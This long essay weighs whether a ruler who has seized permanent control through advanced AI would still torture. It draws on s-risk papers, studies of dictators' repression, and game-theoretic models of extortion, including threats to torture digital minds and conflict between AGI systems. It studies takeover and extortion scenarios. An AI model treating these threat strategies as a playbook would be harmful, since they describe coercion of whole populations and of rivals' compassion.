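# Torture in a Dystopian Future: Means or End, and What Suffering at Scale Would Cost

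## The question and the terms it needs

Writers on the long-term future have asked what would happen to suffering if one person or small group used advanced technology to take control of the world and never had to give it up. Here, "the ruler" means whoever holds that control. In the pure form of the case, the ruler has no rivals, owns machines that carry out any order, and can draw on the energy of many stars. Many familiar reasons for torture would no longer apply. There would be no conspiracy to uncover and no need to frighten the population into obedience, because no rebellion could succeed. The question is whether the ruler would still torture anyone and, if so, how many.

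How much a ruler wants others to suffer may not match how much suffering there is. One ruler might keep a single old enemy in agony for ever and leave everybody else in peace. Another might wish nobody any harm and still run an economy in which trillions of minds suffer because nobody checks. The problem therefore involves psychology (why people hurt each other, and which of those reasons would last) and accounting (how much of the enormous resources available would go to each). Members of the online forum LessWrong debated both subjects in April and May 2026, in response to Habryka's *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026). CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", very roughly what people would want if they had learned and thought much more.

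### Why anyone would suffer

Instrumental torture is suffering that an agent inflicts as a means to something else the agent wants. A small example is a school bully who twists a child's arm to get lunch money. He would stop once he had the money, and he would use another method if it were easier.

Suppose he has the money and keeps twisting, because he likes the noise. That is terminal torture: the agent wants the suffering itself and has no further aim. ("Terminal" has nothing to do with death here. Philosophers use the word for a goal that stands at the end of a chain of reasons.)

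Retributive torture is suffering that an agent inflicts because it believes the victim deserves it. A widow may hope that her husband's murderer is miserable in prison, even though his misery will not deter anyone or bring her husband back. Her wish depends on her belief that he is guilty, although it looks terminal. If she learned that the police had arrested the wrong man, she would stop wanting him to suffer.

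By-product suffering is suffering that nobody wants or uses. A caged hen can suffer without anyone being a torturer, because the shopper wants cheap eggs, the farmer wants to sell them, and both would be just as content if the hen felt nothing.

A rough test for telling these apart is to offer the agent the same result without the suffering and see whether they accept. The test is harder to apply when the torturer enjoys the suffering. A commenter under Habryka's post suggested that a sadist values the feeling of enjoyment, that power over the victim is only a means to it, and that most sadists would give up cruelty if it started to feel awful. On that view, nearly all apparently terminal torture is instrumental. Habryka answered that the same argument turns every preference into a preference for the feeling of having it satisfied, and he doubted that most people would choose to have that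 feeling delivered directly to their brains. It seems simpler to say that someone who delights in another's pain as such wants the pain, and to count that as terminal. But the commenter's point still matters in practice, because a torturer who cares only about the thrill would accept a puppet that screams convincingly, while one who cares whether the screams are real would not.

### Abundance, digital minds and s-risks

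Abundance is the condition in which labour and energy no longer limit what the ruler can do. Some people expect it after machines surpass humans, with machines building more machines that collect the output of one star after another. The ruler would still have to divide resources among projects, because a star that powers one project cannot power another at the same time. Another commenter on Habryka's post observed that scarcity is relative to what an agent wants, and that some possible agents would never have enough.

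A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. Nobody knows whether such a mind could feel anything, but arguments about a future ruler's victims mostly assume, for argument's sake, that it could. If so, a tyrant could hurt far more victims by making a million copies of one digital mind. The copies would need electricity instead of food and prisons, and torture would never kill them.

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that a single star might support $10^{25}$ minds, and another estimate that humanity could eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a billion of the minds around just one such star were in torment,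 there would be $10^{16}$ victims, more than a million times the number of people alive today, and the future could still be delightful for everyone else.

Sotala and Gloor separate the amount of suffering in such a future from whether the future is bad overall. They call it an astronomical suffering outcome if the absolute amount is that large, however small the fraction of minds involved. It is a net suffering outcome if, at some point in time, more people live mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones, and a pan-generational one if the same holds over all the lives that will ever exist. Their simplified sum counts a mostly happy life as +1 and a mostly unhappy life as −1. Many people would reject that symmetry for torture. They would require many good years to outweigh each year of it, and some would say that no number is enough. A person's exchange rate is the number of good life-years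 they judge necessary to outweigh one life-year of torture. Two people with different exchange rates can agree on every fact about a ruler's future and still disagree about whether an empty universe would have been better.

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts these risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal causes a lot of suffering, and the agents either don't care or won't give up the efficiency to avoid it. His model is factory farming, though he notes that it is too small to be an s-risk itself. Agential s-risks arise when somebody wants to cause harm. His examples are sadism, hatred of an out-group, vengeance, and threats between the parties to a war. Natural s-risks arise without any powerful agent. An example would be animals on countless planets starving and eating one another as they do on Earth. He finds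 this less worrying than the other kinds because nobody has seen any sign of life elsewhere.

By-product suffering is close to Baumann's incidental class. The other three motives fall in his agential class. Sadism counts as terminal torture, vengeance as retributive torture, and carrying out a threat to make the other side yield as instrumental torture. Hatred of an out-group could be terminal or retributive, depending on whether the hater thinks the group has done something to deserve it. Natural suffering has no motive, but if a ruler filled new planets with wildlife, Baumann would class the resulting suffering as incidental.

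The categories don't fit every case neatly. Baumann treats suffering in worlds simulated for entertainment as incidental, and he mentions gladiators and public executions as evidence that people enjoy violent shows. The suffering is a by-product if the audience only wants a good show, since unfeeling actors would do, but it is terminal if the audience wants the pain to be real, even if it is sold as entertainment. Experiments vary in a similar way. A researcher who causes agony in order to study it is using the agony as a means, but the suffering is a by-product if the researcher is studying how minds make predictions and hurts some of them along the way.

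Baumann offers his scenarios as informed guesses and thinks that together they might make up a small fraction of s-risks.

### Four factors and one product

The amount of suffering in any of these futures is a product of four quantities:

$$\text{suffering} = \text{resources available} \times \text{share spent on it} \times \text{suffering minds per unit of resource} \times \text{time}$$

With resources measured in stars and time in years, the answer is in victim-years. The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing on its own. It also treats every year of torture as equally bad, which is surely wrong. But it shows which of its terms an argument about the ruler has to address.

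Suppose again that one star can run Bostrom's $10^{25}$ minds. A ruler who hates a thousand people and torments each of them, as a digital mind, for a billion years uses about $10^{-22}$ of the star and produces $10^{12}$ victim-years. A ruler who sets aside a billionth of the star for torture produces $10^{16}$ victim-years in the first year, ten thousand times the first ruler's total.

Technology and physics largely determine how many minds a star can run, secure control allows the suffering to continue for longer, and motive determines the share of resources used. A satiable preference is a desire that a fixed quantity satisfies, however rich the agent becomes. As the ruler acquires more stars, its share shrinks in proportion and the number of victims stays the same. A scaling preference takes more resources as the agent has more, and if its share stays constant, the number of victims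 grows with the empire. Nobody sets aside a share for by-product suffering, so the relevant share is that of the project that causes it, which could be most of the budget. The third factor then counts only the minds in that project that suffer.

### Extrapolated volition

What the ruler wants on first taking power may differ from what the ruler would want after a thousand years of learning and reflection. Extrapolated volition is an attempt to describe what the ruler would want after that reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it as a goal for a superhuman AI, starting from the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. In a clear sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition, as opposed to his decision to ask for box A.

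He then extends the idea much further. Our extrapolated volition is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Much of the idea's moral content comes from the last clause. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow hating anyone. If he became the person he hopes to be, he would be horrified at his former self, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

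If Fred were proud of his hatred instead of disapproving of it, this argument would give no reason to leave the murder out. Yudkowsky also says that a person's volition should take into account only the desires that the person would want included, and a contented torturer might want his desire to torture included.

The word "coherent" mainly concerns what happens when there are many people. Yudkowsky's proposal was to combine the extrapolated volitions of all humankind and act where they strongly agree. A strong wish of a tenth of humanity could counter a weak and confused wish of sixty per cent, and he wanted it to be easier to block an action than to bring one about. Under such a scheme one man's wish to torture would run into everyone else's objections. A lone ruler's extrapolated volition has no such brake. (Commenters in 2026 complained that Habryka had used the abbreviation for a single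 person. "Extrapolated volition" is the safer term for that.)

Nobody has worked out the procedure in detail. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI takes its knowledge of Fred's brain and does "something complicated" with it. One of Habryka's critics thought this made the whole debate futile, since without an exact definition we can't know what anybody's extrapolated volition would contain. That seems too strong, because people can still say something about which wishes rest on mistakes. But the lack of an exact definition is a reason to distrust confident claims in either direction.

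### The exchange of 2026

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, published his post by 19 April 2026. He wrote it quickly, and he hoped that someone would one day make a better case. He grants that Putin is a bad man who has done terrible things, and he chose him as the example mostly because of a joke about a five-year-old. His claim is that even Putin's extrapolated volition would probably produce a good future, certainly when the alternatives are an empty universe or one that runs on the values of an animal or a present-day chatbot left to itself. He had in mind people who would sooner race to build powerful AI than risk letting a foreign autocrat have it. The argument against a future full of torture has four steps:

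1. Cruelty is mostly a demand of office. A leader who depends on a small coalition has to buy off cronies and crush rivals, whatever he would personally prefer. Take away the need to hold on to power and most of the reason for cruelty goes too.
2. Optimised production would not suffer. The ideal cow for making meat is a mass of muscle and fat cells with no mind attached, and Habryka expects the same of any algorithm that someone builds purely for a purpose.
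3. Hatred of particular people needs few resources. Someone who hates Bob can torture him for ever on the old Earth, and can do the same to thousands of other enemies, without touching the rest of the universe.
4. Mass torture needs new victims. To outweigh the good in such a future, the ruler would have to create people in order to torture them, trillions of copies of Bob for instance, and Habryka thinks that very few minds would want this.

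The first replies were mostly hostile. Several commenters thought Habryka had overlooked people who enjoy tyranny for its own sake, and one rated a future in which Putin gets a superhuman AI as worse, in expectation, than human extinction. On 6 May 2026, another forum member replied in a separate post that many individuals' extrapolated volitions would be bad, because people who value the suffering of others are not especially rare. Much of the disagreement is about how common such people are and whether reflection would change them, since Habryka had never said they were impossible.

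Other commenters doubted that a man like Putin would reflect on his values at all, even with a superhuman AI at his service. Habryka found it hard to imagine that he wouldn't over centuries or millennia, but his argument assumes an AI that understands the ruler well and prevents stupid mistakes. He conceded that most worlds in which Putin ends up in charge would probably be much dumber than that.

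## Torture as a means of control

Habryka's argument starts from the claim that rulers are cruel mostly because holding power requires it. Knowing what rulers have wanted from torture, and how well it has worked, helps in judging that claim.

### What rulers use torture for

*Torture and Democracy* (Rejali, 2009), a history of modern torture, describes three models of how states come to practise it. In the national security model, officials who face an emergency torture suspected enemies, mainly for information. In the juridical model, courts value confessions so highly that the police torture suspects to get them. In the civic discipline model, the police hurt vagrants, migrants and petty criminals to keep the streets orderly, even though there is no emergency and nobody needs a confession. Rulers have also used torture to break political opponents and to drive forced labourers.

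People most often defend torture as a way to get information, but the evidence that it works is poor. The torturer must hold someone who knows the answer, get it while it still matters, and recognise it among everything else the prisoner says. *Book of the Week*, a Times Higher Education review of Rejali's history, reports that interrogators struggle to work out who knows anything, that uncooperative prisoners tell plausible lies, that cooperative ones make confident mistakes, and that some prisoners name their enemies to settle old scores. Bell, in *Behind This Mortal Bone*, calls the widespread belief that torture is the most effective way to interrogate people the "torture myth".

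The best-known successes of torture may have had other causes. The Dish's *Torture Doesn’t Work* (2008) attributes the Gestapo's efficiency to informers, who repeatedly betrayed the resistance, and adds that people found it more convenient to say the Gestapo had beaten the truth out of its prisoners. In Algiers in 1957, French troops under General Jacques Massu tortured suspects and within seven months destroyed the city's network of the FLN, which was fighting for Algerian independence and bombing civilians. But Salon's *Does torture work?* (2004) attributes that victory to overwhelming force in a very confined space.

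Torture may still sometimes produce a true answer. Franklin (2009), in *Evidence Gained from Torture*, treats whether it does as a question of fact to settle before any question of law, and his subtitle includes the word "checkability". Torture is presumably most useful when the torturer can test the answer at once, as with the combination of a safe. A ruler whose machines can open any safe and record every conversation would have little use for torture even in such cases.

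A confession, however, can be useful even if it is false. O'Donnell, also reviewing Rejali, recalls Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, whose statements under torture helped to establish a connection between al-Qaeda and Saddam Hussein that has since been discredited. The statements were worthless as intelligence, but American leaders cited the connection as grounds for invading Iraq. Torture is quite good at producing such statements, but a ruler gains from them only while there is a court or a public to convince, one that gives them weight and doesn't know or care how the interrogators got them.

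Deterrence has a more exact logic. Suppose someone would gain $b$ from an act of disloyalty. Let $p$ be the chance of punishment if he commits it, $q$ the chance that he suffers the same punishment anyway, though innocent, and $s$ how bad the punishment is. If he weighs these things up, he obeys when

$$(p - q)\,s > b$$

With poor police, $p$ might be 0.02 and $q$ 0.01, and the punishment has to be more than a hundred times as bad as the gain is good to deter anyone. With near-perfect surveillance, $p$ might be 0.99, and a punishment that only slightly outweighs the gain is enough. If the police seize people at random, $p$ equals $q$ and no punishment deters anyone, however severe it is.

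Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that older dictatorships used gruesome punishments because states with limited capacity missed most disloyal acts and had to deter them through terror. The punishments also had to be publicized. Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic had a dead rebel's body paraded in a chair and forced the man's supporters to dance with it, and Franco had a special sentence that meant strangulation with press coverage. Rejali and other scholars quoted in *Torture as Means of Social Control* (2004) accept that torture can work as intimidation, as it did in Saddam Hussein's Iraq, where fear also led people to inform. The Dish argues that the expectation of torture can instead discourage informing, and that the parents who turned in one of the London bombers in 2005 would not have done so if they had expected the police to torture him. Both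 could be true, since some people inform out of fear and others because they trust the police and think it is right.

Violence can also provoke the resistance it should prevent. Guriev and Treisman cite a study of 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which governments met unarmed protest with violence and more than 25 people died. The crackdown set off further mobilisation in 30 per cent of them and defections from the security forces in 17 per cent. (These were mostly killings in public, so they are only indirect evidence about torture.)

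Breaking opponents by torture works if their movement depends on a few people the ruler can reach, and if angrier people won't replace them. When the Polish security services murdered a popular priest, Jerzy Popieluszko, in the 1980s, they set off a wave of protest. Gentler methods may work just as well. Fidel Castro jailed some Cuban dissidents for more than ten years. His brother Raúl held dissidents for a few days at a time, and Guriev and Treisman think this was enough to intimidate them. Dragu and Lupu observe that governments tend to turn to torture and mass killing once activists have mobilised, which suggests that a government able to stop activists from mobilising would need such violence less.

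Forced labour is the simplest case. Pain can make a man dig faster if an overseer can see how much he has dug. It is much less useful for work that needs care or invention, because the overseer can't easily tell a poor effort from a hard problem. If machines did both kinds of work better, a ruler would have no economic reason to torture workers.

### Cruelty as a condition of office

Habryka took his view of dictators from *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith. They start from the observation that every leader needs the backing of a group of supporters, the winning coalition, to stay in power. This group includes millions of voters in a democracy, but in a dictatorship it may be a few hundred generals, police chiefs and businessmen.

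Suppose a ruler has a billion dollars to spend on staying in power. If he needs the support of a thousand people, he can give each of them a million dollars. If he needs ten million supporters, equal shares come to a hundred dollars each, and he does better to build roads and schools that they can all use. The number of supporters he needs therefore largely determines whether he governs by bribery or by public services, even if he has no preference between them.

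A ruler who bribes his supporters to stay in power also has reasons to be cruel. Everyone else pays for the bribes and so has a reason to revolt, which means he has to keep them frightened or disorganised. His supporters would desert him for a rival who offered more, so he has to watch them and get rid of possible rivals early. A kind dictator who spent the bribe money on hospitals would soon lose power to someone less kind. Habryka concludes that much of what looks like evil in such leaders is a selection effect, and he guesses that Putin takes no pleasure in faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals.

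The record only loosely fits the idea that a small coalition forces a leader to be cruel, which predicts the worst repression where one man rules and answers to the fewest people. Treisman, writing for the website Re:Russia, finds that dictatorships do become more repressive as power shifts towards a single person. But in the figures he and Guriev collected for 1946 to 2015, military dictatorships held more political prisoners on average than personal dictatorships, and one-party regimes committed more political killings. He warns that nearly all such data are rough.

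Rulers in similar positions also differ a lot in how cruel they are. Guriev and Treisman give about 16 reported political killings a year under King Hassan of Morocco and fewer than one a year under his son Mohammed, who inherited the same throne. The son may have faced fewer threats, but every generation of dictators they studied included some whom hardly anyone accused of killing people. Holding power seems to make cruelty useful while still leaving the ruler a good deal of choice. If a ruler had no coalition to please and no rivals to fear, the use of cruelty would depend entirely on what that ruler chose.

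### The argument that control makes torture obsolete

Put together, these points suggest a general argument:

1. Rulers torture people to secure compliance.
2. Surveillance, persuasion and loyal machines secure compliance more cheaply, or make it unnecessary.
3. Agents drop a means once a cheaper one serves the same end.

So a ruler with secure control will give up instrumental torture.

The claim that rulers torture for compliance holds for most of the cases above, but there are exceptions. Guriev and Treisman mention Mussolini, who hoped violence would turn Italians from a "race of sheep" into a tougher people. A threat to torture prisoners may also be aimed at a rival power. Motives can be mixed, too. Guriev and Treisman write that the point of public atrocities "is not just sadism", which allows that sadism may play a part. If a policeman tortures suspects because he wants names and also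 because he enjoys it, a better source of names removes only one of his reasons. The argument does not apply to a ruler who tortures for the sake of torturing, as O'Brien claims the Party does in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

### Huxley's forecast and the softer dictators

In an October 1949 letter to George Orwell, reprinted in Letters of Note's *1984 v a Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley doubted that rule by "the boot-on-the-face" could go on indefinitely, because it was arduous and wasteful. His novel *Brave New World*, published 17 years earlier, depicts a government that keeps its subjects drugged and contented. He thought rulers would discover within a generation that conditioning infants and hypnotising people with the help of drugs worked better than clubs and prisons. He also thought that making people love their servitude would satisfy the lust for power as completely as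 flogging them. This claim about what rulers enjoy could be false even if he was right about efficiency.

His timing was wrong. A generation after 1949 was the 1970s, and most of the dictators who took office in that decade held more than a thousand political prisoners at some point. No government ruled by hypnosis, but a shift of the general kind he described does seem to have come later.

Guriev and Treisman studied every leader who first took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five consecutive years. They used more than 950 sources, including human rights reports and truth commissions, to estimate each leader's political killings and political prisoners up to 2015. They counted a death as a political killing if a non-violent person died at the hands of the state for political reasons. This included deaths in custody but not deaths in two-sided fighting.

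| Share of dictators with | Earlier group, by decade of taking office | Those who took office in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| more than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| more than 1,000 political prisoners in the worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| more than 100 political prisoners in the worst year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| allegations of torturing political dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

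Guriev and Treisman repeated the comparison using only dictators who had left office within ten years and had not faced civil wars or major insurgencies. The share with more than ten killings a year still fell from 61 per cent for the 1970s group to 17 per cent for the 2000s group, so rarer civil wars don't explain the fall in killings. Better monitoring should have raised the recorded killings for recent dictators, so the true fall may be larger.

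Informational autocrats, a newer type of dictator, stay in power by convincing the public that they are competent, and visible brutality undermines that impression. In a comparison of speeches, words related to violence made up 1.41 per cent of what old-style dictators said, compared with 0.51 per cent for informational autocrats and 0.65 per cent for democratic leaders. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran intelligence for Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, had organised death squads. But when an aide suggested death threats against a television magnate, Montesinos preferred to strip the man of his citizenship and use the rules on foreign media ownership against him.

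All this supports the idea that rulers switch to cheaper methods, but the decline in torture is small. Three-quarters of the most recent group still faced allegations, and the measure records only whether anyone made them, not how many people were tortured. Some of the decline may also be concealment, since outside scrutiny might lead torturers to hide their abuse rather than stop. Guriev and Treisman read the decline as a sign that dictators are keener to avoid a reputation for abuse. Rejali, describing his book in his *Curriculum Vitae*, says that he concentrates on techniques that leave little evidence, which he associates more with democracies than with dictatorships.

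The causes of the change are a bigger obstacle to projecting it forward. Guriev and Treisman give most weight to economic modernisation and higher education, which make people harder to control by crude repression, followed by international ties, the human rights movement and new technology. After the Tiananmen Square massacre, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore told the Chinese premier, Li Peng, that his mistake had been to put on such a show with the world's television cameras there. Lee had once cut off the water and electricity to students occupying their schools and waited for them to give up. A ruler of the whole world would have less need to torture people than Lee's generation had, but also less reason to hold back, because there would be no foreign cameras.

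### The return of open repression

Guriev and Treisman's figures end in 2015, and the trend has since reversed. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses country experts' ratings to compare 2025 with 2015. Freedom from political torture got substantially worse in 33 countries, putting it among the report's twenty most widely declining indicators for the first time. A country counts if its score drops by at least half a point on a scale of a few points and the change exceeds the margin of error. The number of closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the executive, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. BTI's *Repression meets resistance*, which uses a separate index, also finds that repression under authoritarian rule has kept rising.

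Russia moved from rule by "spin" to rule by fear under Putin. Guriev and Treisman once classed him as a spin dictator, but Meduza's *Putin’s ‘fear dictatorship’* (2023) reports that they had already warned in their 2022 book of his growing reliance on force. Guriev, writing for Project Syndicate, says that Putin gave up the spin model completely once he realised that the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 would not bring a quick victory. Treisman agrees that Russia has become much more repressive, but considers it less repressive than many twentieth-century military and one-party dictatorships.

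Better surveillance does not seem to make dictatorships less violent. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) combined six expert ratings, covering things like internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring, into an index of digital repression in dictatorships since 2000. Digital repression was associated with a lower risk of protest, but also with more torture and imprisonment. They conclude that dictators use digital tools to make older forms of repression more effective. Similarly, a CPH Tech Policy Brief on the political scientist Anita Gohdes's research links nationwide internet shutdowns to higher levels of state repression.

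East Germany's secret police needed roughly one spy for every 66 citizens, while software can now search everybody's messages and produce a list of dissidents. This could lead to more torture, because a government that could once find only a few suspects can now find thousands. But a frightened government might also use every means of repression at once. Cambodia's rulers used brute force against protests over the 2013 election and blocked Facebook in the same period, and it is hard to say that either measure led to the other.

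These findings count against the idea that each improvement in control reduces torture, but less against the idea that complete control would end the need for it. All these governments were insecure, and Russia's became more violent when it got into trouble, as one would expect if the violence was a means of keeping control. Torture may well increase while a ruler is taking over and fall only once nobody can resist. If so, a ruler who is never quite sure that the takeover is finished might prolong this dangerous period for a very long time.

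### Whether rulers drop a means they no longer need

The history of interrogation is a reason to question the claim that agents give up one method when another would achieve the same end with fewer resources. If Rejali and Bell are right, torture has long been a bad way to get information, and officials with better methods available kept using it because they believed it worked. They did not compare the methods accurately, and their superiors did not make them.

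Organisations also develop interests of their own. Guriev and Treisman describe members of security forces who prefer raw repression and sometimes commit atrocities to compromise their leader, hoping he will then have to rule by force. An interrogation department's staff, budget and promotions depend on having people to interrogate, and its officers are the ones who tell the ruler how many enemies he still has. Old regimes also taught their agents that opponents were evil, partly to motivate violence, and an agent who has learned to think that way may go on wanting to punish people after the danger has passed.

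Loyal machines would remove some of this, since a truly loyal machine has no career to protect. But they may carry out an old order forever. Suppose a new ruler tells his machines to torture anyone who plots against him, and a century later plotting has become hopeless. A human secret police would grow old and corrupt and have to recruit replacements, but the machines would still be torturing every teenager who fantasised about a coup, unless somebody thought to change the order.

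The pressure to change it would be weak. A dictator today who tortures needlessly runs some risk. Among those who left office between 1946 and 2013, the chance of exile, prison or death within a year was 0.49 for leaders who had faced accusations of torturing political detainees and 0.26 for the rest. Guriev and Treisman do not claim that torture caused the difference, and violence may have kept other dictators in office so long that they are missing from the data. Still, a leader who believed those odds would have a reason to torture less, while a secure and enormously rich ruler would have hardly any. The inequality for deterrence sets a minimum severity but no maximum, so a ruler who finds that a small fine would keep order can still use torture, at an expense too small for him to notice.

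This argument is incomplete, because the more completely control removes the need for torture, the fewer drawbacks there are to continuing it. Something else has to make the ruler stop, such as a mild dislike of pointless suffering or an adviser who points it out. Most people would need little more than that, and an instrumental torturer by definition has no attachment to the torture itself. Instrumental torture would therefore probably end because somebody decided to stop it, rather than on its own.

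### A ruler who needs nobody

Depending on other people has also given rulers one of their main reasons to treat them well. Even a selfish king needed soldiers who could march and peasants who could pay taxes. In *The Dictator's Handbook*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that governments with plenty of oil can neglect their people more easily, because they can pay their supporters with oil revenue without needing anyone else to be healthy or educated. A ruler whose machines did all the work and fighting would depend on people even less than an oil state does, since an oil state still needs oil workers.

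The same reasoning applies to less repressive dictators. Treisman finds less repression where people are better educated. One plausible reason is that an advanced economy needs educated people and works badly if they are terrified. If machines replaced those people, dictators would lose this reason to limit repression.

A means of control that takes fewer resources than torture isn't necessarily kinder. If a ruler wants his opponents out of the way, killing them takes fewer resources than torturing them, and probably fewer than persuading them. By itself, the argument from control gives him no reason to prefer Huxley's contented subjects to an empty planet. The argument could be entirely correct, and torture could disappear, without anyone being better off.

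Habryka answers that rulers value people for more than their usefulness. He points out that Putin has friends and almost certainly people he loves, and that a patriot would like to see his country prosper. A ruler who wants admiration also has some reason to keep admirers, and Habryka guesses that their suffering would spoil the admiration slightly. One critic, however, thinks that politics selects above all for callousness. He imagines a dictator who leaves most of the universe idle to prolong his own life and keeps a small circle of people who live and die at his whim. Habryka replies that nearly everyone wants children and wants those children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the cosmos.

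Indifference would mostly produce death or neglect. Abandoning all eight billion people now alive to hunger and disease would be one of the worst things anyone had ever done, but it would cause a tiny fraction of the suffering in the earlier example of a single star, and that suffering would end when they died. To cause suffering on the larger scale, an indifferent ruler would have to keep making minds that can suffer, for some purpose unrelated to controlling them.

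## Suffering as a threat between rivals and as a by-product

A ruler with nobody left to control might still create minds that suffer, either to threaten a rival who cares about them or because such minds do something useful. Threats are possible only while there is a rival, either because several powers share the universe or because one of them has not finished taking it over. Suffering as a by-product could occur under any ruler with large projects, even one without rivals.

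### When a threat pays

*Factors of extortion scenarios* starts with a simple case. Alice and Bob each have 10,000 dollars and care only about money. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her 500 dollars. She threatens to press it unless he sends her 1,000 dollars.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 10,000 | 10,000 |
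| Bob pays | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | 9,500 | 0 |

Let $q$ be the probability Bob assigns to Alice pressing the button if he refuses. Paying leaves him with 9,000 dollars for certain, and refusing leaves him with $10{,}000(1-q)$ on average, so paying is better for him whenever $q$ is above 0.1. Alice's threat doesn't need to be very believable, because the button would hurt Bob much more than the payment.

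Now let $p$ be the chance that Bob pays, and suppose Alice is sure to press the button if he doesn't. On average the threat makes her richer if

$$1000\,p - 500\,(1-p) > 0$$

which means that $p$ has to be above one third. Suppose she puts it at 0.4, and she is right. She expects to gain 100 dollars, so she makes the threat, although she will probably end up pressing the button. Bob may refuse because he thinks she is bluffing or because he never pays anybody, and she can't tell in advance which sort of Bob she has met. The worst outcome can therefore be the likeliest one even when the threatener has judged the odds correctly.

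Once Bob has refused, pressing the button gains Alice nothing and costs her 500 dollars. Unless she has set a machine to press it automatically, she needs some other reason to go through with it, such as protecting her reputation. A mafioso who carries out his threats gets respect, and his next threat is more credible. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively suggests that such effects hurt the threatener more often than not, since people stop trading with someone who behaves like this. Bob has a reputation too. If he pays, other people learn that threatening him works, so paying may cost him much more than 1,000 dollars. The United States has a public policy of refusing terrorists' ransom demands for similar reasons.

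Bob can threaten Alice back. Suppose he has a button that destroys 2,000 dollars of hers and 1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat now costs Alice 2,500 dollars, so the threat is worth making only if its chance of success is above five sevenths, or about 71 per cent. Alice is therefore less likely to make the threat, but if she does and it fails, the two of them lose 13,500 dollars instead of 10,500, and Bob ends up in debt.

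### Victims who have nothing to do with the quarrel

Suppose instead that Alice and Bob rule neighbouring empires, and that Bob minds when strangers suffer. Alice wants one of his stars. She threatens to create $N$ digital minds and torture them unless he hands it over. If $v$ is how much Bob values the star and $w$ is how much he minds the torture of one stranger, he gives in when

$$N > \frac{v}{q\,w}$$

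Suppose he would give up the star to spare a million people. If he is sure Alice means it, she has to threaten slightly more than a million. If he thinks there is a one in ten chance she means it, she has to threaten ten million. If he also cares only a tenth as much about digital minds as about other people, she has to threaten a hundred million.

The formula does not include how badly Alice wants the star. That affects whether she makes a threat at all, but Bob's values and doubts determine who the victims are and how many are needed to persuade him. She may have no interest in their suffering itself. The formula also gives only a minimum. A bigger threat is more persuasive, and if running another billion copies of a mind in pain takes almost no resources, she has little reason to stay near the minimum. Sotala and Gloor mention the possibility that civilisations would build computers to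 produce as much suffering as possible per unit of energy, to extort agents who want to reduce suffering.

If Bob didn't care about strangers, $w$ would be zero and the threat would be pointless, so this kind of extortion works only on the compassionate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that most agents should want to make extortion harder, since they don't know whether they will make threats or receive them, but that an agent who expects only to make them has no such interest. A callous ruler like Alice is close to that position with threats of torture, because Bob would presumably be reluctant to torture her subjects and she might not mind if he did. He could still threaten to blow up her stars.

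### Whether capable rivals would come to terms

Everyone in these examples would rather reach an agreement than have a threat carried out. Two empires that agree on which would win a war can divide the stars roughly as the war would have, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Habryka argues similarly about AI systems. He expects any race between them to end with the systems agreeing to stop and reflect on their joint values, because they would all prefer that and would be far better than people at communicating. When a commenter imagined Putin picking fights with distant civilisations, Habryka answered that this would be a mistake by Putin's own standards and that a capable AI would tell Putin so.

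Better communication would help rivals avoid conflict. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, asks why very capable AI systems might still end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another available one. Sometimes they have private information and a reason to hide it. For example, one country may attack another because it thinks the other will probably give up without much of a fight. Sometimes neither side can make a binding promise. A country about to become much stronger might like to promise not to abuse its strength, but if its neighbour can't rely on the promise, the neighbour may attack while it still can.

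Advanced AIs might be able to solve both problems. An AI could let a rival inspect copies of it until the rival understood its intentions, or the two could jointly build a successor whose goal was to keep the treaty. But Clifton points out that these measures take time to design, and a system in the middle of a race may not want to wait. Early systems might also be able to start a terrible war before they can explain themselves to each other. Very complex civilisations might be impossible to summarise, so the only way to learn how hard one would fight would be to simulate it fighting, which would take a lot of computing power.

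The ability to make binding promises can cause a disaster. Suppose two empires have to divide a hundred stars. One binds itself to punish any settlement that gives it fewer than 60, and the other, without knowing this, binds itself to punish any that gives it fewer than 50. Each demand may have been a reasonable gamble, but together they add up to 110, so no division can satisfy both. Greater credibility would not help, because both empires are already fully credible. Clifton suggests that they could add a clause in advance that sends incompatible demands to another round of bargaining. He also warns that greater credibility might encourage agents to make threats more often and increase total losses.

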